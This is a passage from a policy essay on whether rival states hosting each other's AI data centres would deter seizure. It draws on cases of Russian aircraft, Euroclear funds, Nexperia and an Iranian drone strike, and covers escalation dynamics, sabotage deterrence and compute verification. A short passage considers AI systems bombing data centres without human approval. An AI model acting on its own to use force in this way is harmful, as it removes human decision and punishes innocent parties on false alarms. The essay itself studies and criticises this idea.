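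Even if Trump and Xi both wanted cross-hosting, Trump couldn't arrange it alone. Private companies own the American data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, as Friedman points out. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and The National expects them to press for tighter regulation of AI. Friedman would start with much smaller steps that either side could reverse, such as crisis hotlines, advance notifications and limited access to each other's declared civilian clusters. The incident channel is a step of about that size, and two months after agreeing to it the two governments still didn't have it running.

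## What past seizures of foreign property show

No government is known to have seized a rival's AI data centre, so the best evidence on whether exposed property deters seizure comes from other kinds of property. Three recent disputes involved Western aircraft in Russia, Russian money in Belgium, and a chipmaker split between the Netherlands and China. In a fourth case, Iran attacked data centres. The owners put their property abroad to make money, not to serve as a hostage, so these cases are imperfect tests of cross-hosting. However, the governments had far more at stake than the players in a laboratory game.

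### Western aircraft in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. After Western sanctions followed, the lessors ended the leases and asked for their aircraft back. On March 10 Russia banned the export of aircraft and aircraft equipment. A lawyer for some of the lessors, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025), said over 400 aircraft were being held. Twelve days after the ban, a Russian minister put the number at almost 800 and added, "The aircraft are staying here," according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Billions up in the air*.

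The West had few Russian aircraft to take in return. The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026) describes one small example, in which easyJet grounded six leased, Russian-owned Airbus jets in Madrid and Cyprus in 2022. The liquidators of the owner's Irish arm now accuse easyJet of unlawfully abandoning the jets.

The West did have a much larger hostage, the roughly €290 billion of Russian funds that Western governments froze immediately after the invasion (Balliauw 2026, *The Euroclear Saga*). But Russia had already lost the use of that money by the time it had to decide about the aircraft, so the threat of a freeze could no longer restrain it. The West could in theory have offered to release some funds in exchange for the aircraft, but the freeze was meant to punish the invasion, and releasing funds would have weakened that punishment. Plan A has the same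 difficulty, because it is hard to use one hostage to enforce two promises.

Russia gained working aircraft without having to send police to take them, because its airlines already had them, along with trained crews and mechanics. Sanctions cut off the official supply of Western spare parts, but McGuireWoods, a law firm that represented one of the lessors, says that with very few exceptions the aircraft never left Russia and are still operating there. In February 2024, 15 Russian airlines were still using aircraft and engines that belonged to AerCap, the largest lessor.

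The owners turned to their insurers, and six owners sued in London. The High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) covers 147 aircraft, 16 separate engines and one other item, with a total insured value of over $4.5 billion. Some insurers argued that the aircraft weren't lost, since airlines were still flying them. The insurers also disagreed about whether the airlines or the Russian government had kept the aircraft, because different policies covered commercial decisions and acts of state. After a five-month trial, the judge ruled that the government's export ban had caused the loss on March 10, 2022, and that the insurers who covered war risks had to pay.

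The owners did not recover everything. AerCap first claimed $3.4 billion and reduced that to around $2 billion after settlements, but its policy limited war-risk payments to $1.2 billion. Another lessor, Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, got back three of its 22 aircraft, according to the judge's ruling in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025). The insurers' appeal had still not been heard in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Double Trouble?*. The insurers argue, among other things, that an aircraft counts as lost only if its owner has no more than a "mere chance" of recovering it, as Oddy (2026) explains in *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*. Lessors are also pursuing the reinsurers behind the airlines' own policies. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers planned to argue that Russian law prevents the lessors from claiming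 directly.

It therefore took a court more than three years to decide that Russia had seized the aircraft, and on which day. A state whose rival could strip an exposed data centre in six weeks couldn't wait that long for a ruling. This is a strong practical reason for a cross-hosting treaty to list the acts that count as seizure.

Insurance also shifted much of the cost of the seizure from the aircraft's owners to insurers. A hostage deters less if someone other than the party it is meant to restrain pays for its loss. If governments had to insure exposed AI compute themselves, the loss would at least fall on the state being deterred.

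### Russian money at Euroclear

Most of the frozen Russian money is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that settles trades in stocks and bonds and holds more than €45 trillion of assets for its clients. The Russian assets were mainly government bonds at first, which turned into cash as they matured. By late 2025, about €176 billion of the roughly €193 billion that Euroclear held for Russia's central bank was cash, according to *Reparations Loan Legal Analysis* (2025). Cash has a captor value close to 1, since the European Union could spend it as easily as Russia could.

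Euroclear had only about €16 billion of its clients' assets at risk in Russia, according to BB.LV's *Euroclear Fears Moscow's Retaliation for Confiscation of Russian Assets* (2025). If the EU took €193 billion and Russia took €16 billion in return, the EU would come out €177 billion ahead. By this arithmetic alone, Russia's ability to seize those assets should not have deterred the EU.

Yet by early December 2026 the EU had not taken the central bank's money. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that it had taken much of the interest, in five payments totalling €8 billion to support Ukraine. In September 2025 the European Commission's president suggested a "reparations loan", under which Ukraine would receive the cash and repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Supporters said this was not a seizure because Russia would keep its claim to the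 money. EU leaders dropped the idea at a summit in December 2025 and borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

Fear of retaliation contributed to that decision. According to Balliauw, many leaders said in the final discussion that they feared Russian countermeasures against their own companies in Russia. Associated Press' *Moscow court orders Euroclear to pay compensation to Russia's central bank* (2026) says the EU set the plan aside after failing to convince Belgium that it would be protected from retaliation. The Kyiv Independent's *Belgian PM raises stakes on Kyiv lifeline* reports that Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had listed retaliation against Euroclear and European firms among the risks. He also asked for guarantees that extended to Euroclear's holdings in countries friendly to Russia, according to Euronews (2025).

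But the leaders had other reasons to refuse. International law generally protects central bank assets, and a 1989 investment treaty might have let Russia take Belgium to arbitration. Italy's prime minister doubted that her parliament would approve an unlimited guarantee for Belgium. Officials also worried that other countries would stop trusting the euro. *Euroclear CEO* (Jha, 2025) reports that Euroclear's chief executive had already described close scrutiny from clients in Asia and the Middle East. And Hungary had just dropped its objection to ordinary EU borrowing, so the leaders had another way to pay.

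It is hard to say which reason was decisive. Balliauw's account draws on Belgian officials, who had an interest in making their resistance look prudent. Late in the summit the Commission accepted most of Belgium's demands for protection, so the loan might have passed if there had been no alternative. The positions of individual countries are also mixed evidence. Belgium, which faced the largest legal claims, led the opposition, but Germany supported the loan even though its companies had long done business in Russia.

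Belgium's role suggests that exposure can restrain a government even when the total gains from seizure exceed the total losses, if the people who would bear the losses can block the decision. The gain from taking the money would have gone to Ukraine and its supporters across the EU, while much of the risk would have fallen on Belgium and one company. Under cross-hosting, American companies with data centres in Mongolia would have good reason to lobby the US government against seizing Chinese data centres in Canada.

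In an earlier, smaller exchange of seizures, Russia confiscated cash from Western investors, and Belgium then allowed Euroclear to compensate them. The compensation was about €3 billion, taken from a €10 billion pool that belonged to sanctioned Russian companies and individuals, according to Reuters' *Europe to hand billions in frozen Russian cash to Western investors*. Europe retaliated by taking the same kind of asset and left most of the pool alone, which fits Schelling's advice to divide a large threat. But it acted only after the Russian seizures, so the case is evidence about retaliation rather than deterrence.

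Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in December 2025, while EU leaders were still debating the loan, and continued the case even after they dropped it. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded the bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $250 billion, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. By then Euroclear, which does not recognise the court's jurisdiction, had sued the central bank in Belgium to block the judgment, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Euronext's *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal* reports that Russia might still try to collect from Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan.

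If restraint brings the EU no relief from lawsuits, it has less reason to continue that restraint. Moscow could reply that the EU still holds its money and extended the freeze indefinitely in December 2025. So far the lawsuits have done Euroclear only modest harm. In the first nine months of 2026, sanctions and Russian countermeasures cost it €233 million directly, while the frozen assets earned €3.6 billion.

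The question of using the Russian assets has already come up again. On November 18, 2026, the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion in 2027, and supporters of using the assets argued that this would spare European taxpayers. The next day, Euroclear told the European Parliament that the proposals for using them were still unworkable, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*. The EU held back in 2025, but it will face the same decision each time Ukraine runs short of money.

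### The two halves of Nexperia

In 2019 the Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia, a Netherlands-based maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened, citing "serious governance shortcomings", according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. The government said it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China, Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports. A Dutch court then suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and stripped Wingtech of control.

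China could respond through Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Beijing temporarily banned exports of the chips packaged there, and carmakers ran short. The plant's location was well known in the industry, but this exposure did not stop the Dutch government from intervening. The government may have underestimated China's response. It may also have thought that Zhang would move the business to China anyway, so holding back would protect little.

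Retaliation changed Dutch policy within weeks. The government suspended its order in November 2025 and the chip shortage eased. But the court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech didn't regain control. Two governments that wanted to return each other's seized data centres could face the same obstacle if their courts had also issued orders.

Neither side had captured a complete company. The Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025 and started looking for new suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. By September 2026 they had restarted the Dongguan plant, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that they were producing chips on larger wafers. Captor value rose as the captor found substitutes, as it would if state B slowly learned to unlock seized AI chips.

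Meanwhile, revenue at Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was more than 90% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. In August a Dongguan court froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until 2029, which will make it harder to negotiate any division of the company. In November Nexperia's Dutch arm began a claim against Wingtech, which Wingtech says is for $2 billion.

Managers appointed by the Dutch court have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest. Wingtech called this an expropriation (ABC Color, *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones*, 2026). In mid-November the Dutch court imposed further restrictions on the company (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). More than a year after the intervention, the two halves of Nexperia were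 competing with each other.

### The attack on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres that Iran neither owned nor hosted on its territory. An arrangement in which two rivals host each other's compute doesn't address this kind of attack by a third country. Iran apparently didn't want to run Amazon's servers, so making them unusable to a captor wouldn't have helped either.

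The US government could threaten Iran in many ways, but it had no comparable Iranian data centres to seize in return. The host governments had strong reasons to keep Amazon's sites working, but an agreement between them and Amazon would not have bound Iran, which sent the drones.

This danger makes cross-hosting less valuable to both parties. In the earlier example, ageing chips and the chance that the arrangement would end gave a yearly discount factor of 0.63. If outsiders also had a 10% chance of destroying the site each year, it would fall to about 0.57. That is still enough to deter seizure when captors can use only a fifth of what they take, but each extra risk leaves the owner with less future income to protect, and so less reason to behave well.

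A strike by an outsider could also look like a breach of the agreement. If drones of unknown origin hit an American site in Mongolia, Washington would have to decide quickly whether China had sent them.

### What exposure prevented and what it only shaped

| Case | What was exposed | First move against property | Response | What the captor could use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
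| Leased aircraft | Over 400 Western-owned aircraft in Russia; about €290 billion of Russian funds in the West | Western governments froze the funds after the invasion | Russia banned aircraft exports | Working aircraft, with crews already in place | Few aircraft returned; litigation continues |
| Euroclear | About €193 billion of Russian central bank assets; about €16 billion of clients' assets in Russia | The EU froze the central bank's assets | Russia confiscated investors' cash and sued | Interest so far; the cash itself if the EU took it | Assets still frozen; debate reopened |
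| Nexperia | Wingtech's Dutch company; that company's plant in China | The Dutch government intervened | China banned exports from the plant | Half a company each, more useful as each side replaced the other | Company split, with lawsuits in both countries |
| Amazon data centres | American-owned sites; no known Iranian equivalent | Iran attacked | No seizure in kind | Nothing | No agreement protects such sites from outsiders |

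Having property within a rival's reach did not stop governments from making the first move in any of these cases. Russia invaded Ukraine while its opponents could freeze about €290 billion of its money. Balliauw finds it mysterious that Moscow hadn't brought most of the money home, and thinks it expected a short war and a weak Western response. If so, the money failed to deter the invasion partly because Russia didn't believe anyone would freeze it. Western governments then froze the money while Russian airlines had hundreds of aircraft owned by Western companies, and the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia despite the company's plant in Dongguan, China.

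The cases contain much better evidence that exposure shapes the response, because governments retaliated with whatever was available. Russia answered a freeze on money by keeping aircraft it already had. China answered a change of corporate control by banning exports from the Dongguan plant, which handled most of Nexperia's chips. States evidently don't need to hold the same kind of asset to hurt each other. Matching data centres would have to add something else, such as a faster response, or one that the other side could predict more accurately.

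Only the EU's refusal to take the central bank's money looks like a prevented seizure, and retaliation was just one of several things the EU feared. The EU had already frozen the money and was spending much of the interest. Exposure to retaliation may therefore deter governments more from an irreversible step than from an early one they can describe as temporary.

### Seizures that never happened

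These cases are well known because somebody took, froze or attacked something. When a minister considers a seizure but drops the idea because of the likely retaliation, there is usually no court case or news report to study. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that exposure rarely works.

Suppose that 100 pairs of rival states have property within each other's reach (the numbers here are invented). In 80 pairs, neither government ever wants to seize any. In the other 20, one government is tempted, and fear of retaliation stops 15 of them. A researcher who studied only the five seizures would conclude that deterrence always fails, although it worked in three-quarters of the cases where a government was tempted. Counting every pair without a seizure as a success would give a 95% success rate, which is also wrong, because 80 of those pairs had nothing to deter.

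Estimating how often deterrence works requires knowing which governments were tempted to seize foreign property. Cabinet papers might show this decades later. The EU's debate is useful because the temptation was public, but one debate isn't enough for an estimate.

Long periods without seizures are also misleading because they partly reflect companies' choice of host. Companies usually invest where they expect governments to leave their property alone, whereas cross-hosting would deliberately put property within a rival's reach. The safety of an American factory in Canada is therefore weak evidence for the safety of an American data centre that China could overrun.

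### How chips differ from aircraft, deposits and factories

AI chips lose value much faster than money does. Russia's frozen deposits will still be worth a great deal if Europe releases them in 2030. A cluster of AI chips frozen in March 2022 and losing 30% of its value each year would have less than a fifth of its value left by December 2026. Freezing money gives governments years to bargain before anyone suffers a permanent loss. A long freeze on chips would cost the owner nearly as much as a seizure, so governments would hardly have the EU's cautious middle option of freezing assets without confiscating them.

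Aircraft are also more durable than chips and easier to remove. In March 2022 a lessor with a cooperative crew could in principle have flown a jet out of Russia in a few hours, which would be impossible with 830 liquid-cooled racks. But Russian crews already knew how to fly and repair the aircraft, and the engines did not need a renewed licence to keep running. The aircraft seizures are therefore a fairly good guide to what would happen to unlocked chips under a local operator. A captor would probably get less from locked chips that the owner's staff had run.

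One half of Nexperia supplied wafers and the other packaged them, so they depended on each other every week. A data centre needs little from its owner from day to day, so a captor could get useful work from it at once. A chip lock with short licences that only the owner could renew would create some of the same dependence. Over several years, so would the need for new chips, unless the captor found another supplier, as Nexperia's Chinese units did.

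A state that seized a data centre could copy the model weights stored there, something none of the earlier captors could do with what they took. Returning the data centre would therefore undo less of the harm than returning an aircraft or a deposit.

The stakes could also be higher. The shortage of Nexperia's chips eased once the two governments backed down, and insurers could pay for aircraft, but neither a reversal nor a payout would make up for losing a race to superintelligence. The disputes over Nexperia and Euroclear lasted long enough for diplomats to negotiate, courts to rule and the EU to find another source of money. Two governments near the end of an AI race might have to decide within days.

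## How a seizure could escalate

When two rivals have only days to decide, each can mistake the other's precaution for the start of an attack. No such crisis over hosted data centres has happened, so this example is hypothetical. A has a 100-megawatt site in B, B has a similar site in A, and a treaty limits AI training.

### From a broken sensor to force

On Monday, B's monitors find that A's site is using more power at night than its declared work requires, and that one network sensor has stopped reporting. A's company may be training a forbidden model, or it may have a faulty sensor and a busy customer. If A is cheating, B gains by acting immediately, because each night of training brings the model closer to completion. The dispute could end that evening if A let B's inspectors replace the sensor and read the logs.

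A's company wants its lawyers to check the request first. On Tuesday B cuts the site's data cables and refuses entry to the next shift of A's engineers. B's officials see this as preserving evidence, but A's government sees it as the start of a seizure. B could ease the tension by saying exactly what it wants to inspect and when it will reconnect the cables.

On Wednesday A orders the company to save what it can. Engineers erase model weights, load racks onto lorries and send their families home. If a seizure is coming, A gains from every rack it gets out. But A would also start by moving its people and property out of B's reach if it planned to seize B's site. The erased disks may also have held the evidence B was looking for. Another twenty racks will leave between Thursday and Friday, so B gains by acting on Thursday. A could still halt the lorries in return for the data cables.

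B warns its own staff in A and sends police into A's site on Thursday night, where they capture most of the chips intact. A's police reach B's site a few hours later and find that B's staff have smashed everything. Each government has now lost one data centre. They might stop there, though A has no working chips to offer in a swap.

Force is now more likely, partly because B is holding several dozen of A's engineers, and some may have been hurt in the raid. A also has nothing left to seize in return, so it can only apply further pressure through sanctions, cyberattacks or troops. If the data centres were in third countries, as in Plan A, soldiers might arrive much earlier. Forethought warns that a state breaking Plan A could disrupt its rival's military operations and airdrop troops to defend its own data centres.

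### Why going first can look prudent

Neither government in this story set out to take the other's chips. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) illustrated the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether such fears can multiply even when both players are rational and understand their predicament.

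Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side would do better by attacking first, even when it fears an attack. A simple example with invented numbers shows when this would be true for data centres. Suppose each state's site is worth 100 to its owner. The state that seizes first captures working chips and gains 100h, where h is the captor value. Its rival seizes the other's site in return but finds the chips smashed and gains nothing. Both states lose their own sites, so the first to seize has a net loss of 100(1 − h), while the second loses 100.

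If A thinks there is a probability q that B is about to seize, waiting costs A an average of 100q. Going first is cheaper when

q > 1 − h.

If h is 0.2, A should wait unless it thinks the chance that B is about to move is above 80%. If h is 0.9, that threshold falls to 10%.

Each government's fear of a seizure can then increase the other's. Suppose h is 0.9, and each government sees a 4% chance that the other has already decided to seize. That chance alone is too low to justify seizing first. But each also sees an 8% chance that the other's leaders are nervous enough to seize in response to a 4% risk. The total risk is 12%, which gives even a calm government a reason to seize first, and its rival can work this out too. At h = 0.2, a 12% risk would be far too low to justify seizing first.

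The captor value also determines how alarming an evacuation is. At h = 0.9, A would gain 90 by seizing B's site. Once A had removed more than a tenth of its own racks, it would have less than 90 left to lose, so it would benefit from a seizure even if B took everything that remained. At twenty racks a day, A would reach that point in just over four days. At h = 0.2, it would have to remove four-fifths of the racks, which would take about a month. If the chips had no locks, B would therefore be right to worry about an evacuation, even if A only wanted to keep its property safe.

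### Minutes to disable, years to replace

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article on accidental war, Schelling argued for strategic forces that didn't have to be launched at the first alarm. A government whose missiles will survive an attack can wait and find out what is happening.

Under cross-hosting, if A seized B's site, B could still send its police to seize the racks A keeps on B's territory. But A could truck those racks away, so B would have to act quickly. A nuclear power does not have this problem, because it can threaten a city next week as well as today. An agreement could reduce the pressure on B by limiting how fast racks may leave.

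Another danger is that staff can destroy the chips within minutes or hours, so a government could make a hasty mistake and still be waiting for a replacement site two years later.

Someone also has to decide when an alarm is serious enough to act on. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or raise a false alarm over a real seagull. More money can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, reducing one usually increases the other.

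Suppose A commits a serious violation in one year out of a hundred. B's monitors catch 95% of violations, but they also raise a false alarm in one out of every ten years without a violation. Only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine, so a government that seized the site at every alarm would usually be punishing an innocent owner.

Plan A would leave governments less time to check for false alarms. Forethought calculates from the AI Futures Project's estimates that the plan's extra compute would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought adds that a violator could copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere just before losing its data centres. If these estimates are roughly right, a government that waited several days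 to rule out a broken sensor might wait too long.

Schelling considered a treaty limiting missiles and asked how many would survive a first strike. Contrary to the usual advice on disarmament, both sides might be safer with more missiles, because an attacker would find it harder to destroy them all at once. Similarly, if all of B's compute in A were in one building, A could capture it in a single raid. If B divided it among six cities, A would need six simultaneous raids, and B's staff could lock the chips at any site A reached late.

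### Threatening sabotage instead

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, relies on sabotage, so a state can carry out the threat without holding any ground. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, summarises the argument using the United States and China. The argument is that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world. China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China, so both would hold back.

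*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, describes this deterrence as potentially stable if states take care to maintain it. It recommends clearly communicated escalation ladders, sequences of increasingly severe responses that both sides understand in advance. It also recommends making data centres more transparent and building AI infrastructure far from population centres, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

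Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls MACD a version of MAIM. The two differ mainly in how much of the vulnerability already exists. One of MAIM's proposers, replying to Wildeford and Delaney online, said that states can already watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of compute, and should preserve that ability as technology changes. Under MACD, states would create the vulnerability by agreement.

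How a state attacks compute affects how its rival is likely to respond. This comparison is a rough judgement, since no major power has tested these threats against another.

| Threat | Can the two sides undo it? | How visible is it? | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by hackers or insiders | Often, if the owner has backups; physical damage takes longer to repair | It may look like a fault, and the culprit may stay hidden | Low at first, but the victim may retaliate with force |
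| Missiles or bombs | No; rebuilding usually takes about two years | Obvious immediately | High near a city, lower at a remote site |
| Destruction by the owner's staff | No | Obvious within hours | Low if the staff can leave |
| Seizure | Yes, while the chips work, but the captor may keep copies of the weights | Obvious immediately | Low unless staff, guards or troops fight |

Sabotage is tempting because it can be done secretly, but a secret attack is a poor warning. If B's hackers ruin a training run and A blames a bug, A doesn't learn what B won't tolerate. If A does identify B as the attacker, it may retaliate in ways unrelated to AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American project is too dangerous.

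Seizure is visible and partly reversible, which makes it better suited to bargaining than a missile strike. But it also puts police and engineers in the same building. MAIM's advice to build data centres away from cities helps less in a seizure, because it doesn't protect the people inside them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. They think such a world would be stable only if states could see into one another's AI projects and had good opportunities to sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from getting the models but weak enough to let rival governments in, a level that a company can't easily aim for.

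### No signal as clear as a launch

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. An attack crossed a clear line, the victim could see it coming, and the victim knew who had launched it. The victim's weapons would probably survive, and its counterattack would probably succeed. States were unlikely to lose control of their weapons, and both sides understood all this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI fails the conditions on clear lines, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they have doubts about the other three.

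The lack of a clear line is probably the most serious problem. A company can approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a missile launch is a single distinct event. The critic of Plan A who debated the AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison. Radar stations could detect a nuclear launch, and each side knew that the other had them. Nuclear deterrence would have worked much less well if the warning had come from a panel of experts who often disagreed.

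MAIM's proposer suggested a clearer line, which a state would cross by setting thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. He expected this process to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. States could refine the line through official and unofficial talks. This is a reasonable answer if the process takes months, but a much weaker one if Plan A's extra compute shortens it to days. Plan A's intended remedy is to publish research activity as it happens. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that rival companies and foreign governments would then notice dangerous work much sooner than auditors who visited once a month.

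The objection matters less when cross-hosting only has to deter seizure, because a government wouldn't need to judge how close a model was to superintelligence. If country B's police locked out country A's engineers, the engineers could call home and report it. B's government might still disguise a seizure as a bankruptcy or an inspection.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought's biggest worry about MACD is that the victim of a violation would do nothing. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side strikes because each expects the other to strike back. Fear of retaliation could also stop China from destroying American data centres after the United States broke the deal, although Plan A depends on China being willing to destroy them. If China did so, it would be accepting a certain economic disaster now to avoid a danger that might never arrive.

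China could also fall further behind. Both countries would keep their pre-deal compute in what Forethought calls cold storage, safe from MACD. By its estimates for 2040, carrying out the threat would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Forethought thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and companies would lobby hard against it.

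Kokotajlo accepts that a government might call its rivals' bluff. In his example, a future president trusts a new safety argument and lets American companies start an intelligence explosion. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and decide against wrecking the economy. He considers this better than an unrestricted race, because everyone would have had years to study the technology, and governments that were frightened enough would still act. But MACD would then deter only violations that look disastrous at the time. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

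The critic also objects that governments could use the same threat in disputes unrelated to AI safety. Because nobody can be sure when an AI project has become dangerous, leaders would give less weight to the possibility that a rival acts for that reason and more to the possibility that it has another motive. Countries would also face different temptations depending on how much they relied on compute.

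Kokotajlo relies on the large losses from destroying compute to prevent this. He would leave lesser disputes to ordinary diplomacy and hopes the destruction of compute would be an "off-ramp" from world war. The prospect of such losses would probably stop a government from destroying compute over a minor dispute, but the government could still threaten to do it. Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government raises the risk of a disaster without quite deciding to cause it. During a tariff dispute, A could renew B's chip licences a few hours later each week. B couldn't be sure that one of the delays wouldn't become permanent, and A could deny making a threat.

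### The missing procedure

The critic also objects that Plan A explains in detail how two countries could destroy each other's compute but hardly says how they would settle a dispute before it got that far. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the work, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States does too.

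The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Because the proposal has no such system, the critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic doubts that the omission is an oversight, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Two parties with one vote each can also deadlock.

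One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be significantly better than the present situation, because it would include research transparency and MACD. He said he would welcome a better design for an international body, and that the group might work on one later.

This reply is persuasive if the alternative is a secret race that both governments already fear. But a government that doubts superintelligence is near would be accepting a new danger to its economy in exchange for protection it doesn't think it needs. The critic also argued that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign, and the author's comparison with the present doesn't address that.

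The parties would also have to agree on who could order the destruction, and Kokotajlo expects those negotiations to be difficult. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, so China and Europe could cheat together.

### What might stop the sequence

Rival governments can still cooperate to reduce these dangers. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling argued that cooperating with potential enemies against surprise attack could improve a country's own military position. A treaty could apply this idea to data centres in several ways, though nobody has tested any of them on compute.

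Graduated responses would give B options on Monday night besides waiting or seizing the site. It might demand an inspection within 24 hours, then slow the site's data links, then cut power to one hall. Each step would end automatically after a few days unless B gave new evidence. This could work well for a suspected breach of contract or a dispute over access. It would be too slow for an intelligence explosion that might finish within days, and a patient cheat could keep its violations just too small to trigger the next step.

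Notice periods would help with the lorries. If B had to give three days' notice before restricting access, A could remove at most sixty racks at twenty a day. That is about 7% of the site, less than the 10% at which seizing B's site becomes worthwhile when h is 0.9. Five days' notice would let A remove 12%, which is above that threshold. But A could also use three days to finish a forbidden training run or copy the results, so a treaty might allow an immediate but brief pause in computing during the notice period.

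An evacuation rule could let staff leave whenever they liked, with a promise from B never to detain them, but limit the removal of racks to roughly the rate of ordinary replacement. An owner that replaced its hardware every four years would move about four racks a week, so removing twenty a day would be a clear warning. Counting racks at a gate is much easier than judging what a model can do. Data is harder to control than racks because an engineer can carry it out in a pocket.

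Forethought also suggests keeping the owner's troops away from its data centres and the countries that host them. That would make it harder for a violator to defend its chips, but hosts might want those troops for their own protection.

A single hotline call could have settled the question of the broken sensor if B had believed the answer. A government that was cheating would also blame the sensor, so the call would have to lead to something B could check, such as immediate access to the network room. Hotlines also need people on both ends with the authority to make that offer at any hour.

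Ordinary arbitration is too slow, as the owners of the aircraft in Russia discovered. A standing panel of engineers might rule within 48 hours on narrow questions, such as whether a sensor had failed or the host had locked out the owner's staff. The panel couldn't settle whether a new training method was dangerous if the best researchers disagreed, but it could take temporary custody of a disputed site and keep the chips off so that neither government gained from the delay.

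Forethought also considers that, as Plan A's compute grew, highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval whenever they detected a violation. This would make the threat much more credible, but it would also remove nearly every chance to stop between Monday and Thursday. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, ten of every eleven bombings would punish a government that had kept its word.

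## How cross-hosting helps and harms verification

Monitors who can see more of what the other side is doing will raise fewer false alarms. Cross-hosting gives the host control of the ground around the owner's data centre, which makes some checks easier than they would be on the owner's soil. But it also gives the owner new reasons to keep the host out of the building and to hide spare chips elsewhere.

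### What inspectors would have to establish

Each party to an AI agreement needs to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) ranks computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because it is essential to the leading developers.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted treaty articles that cover all three questions. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Each government would have 120 days to find its existing clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and quantities. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until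 inspectors had certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

The draft's main limit on chip use applies to training, measured by total arithmetic operations. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to help check compliance. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

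In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the available methods and recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. They also describe "compute accounting", a way to check how the chips are used. The operator records what every chip has done, verifiers rerun a sample of that work, and the operator then shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

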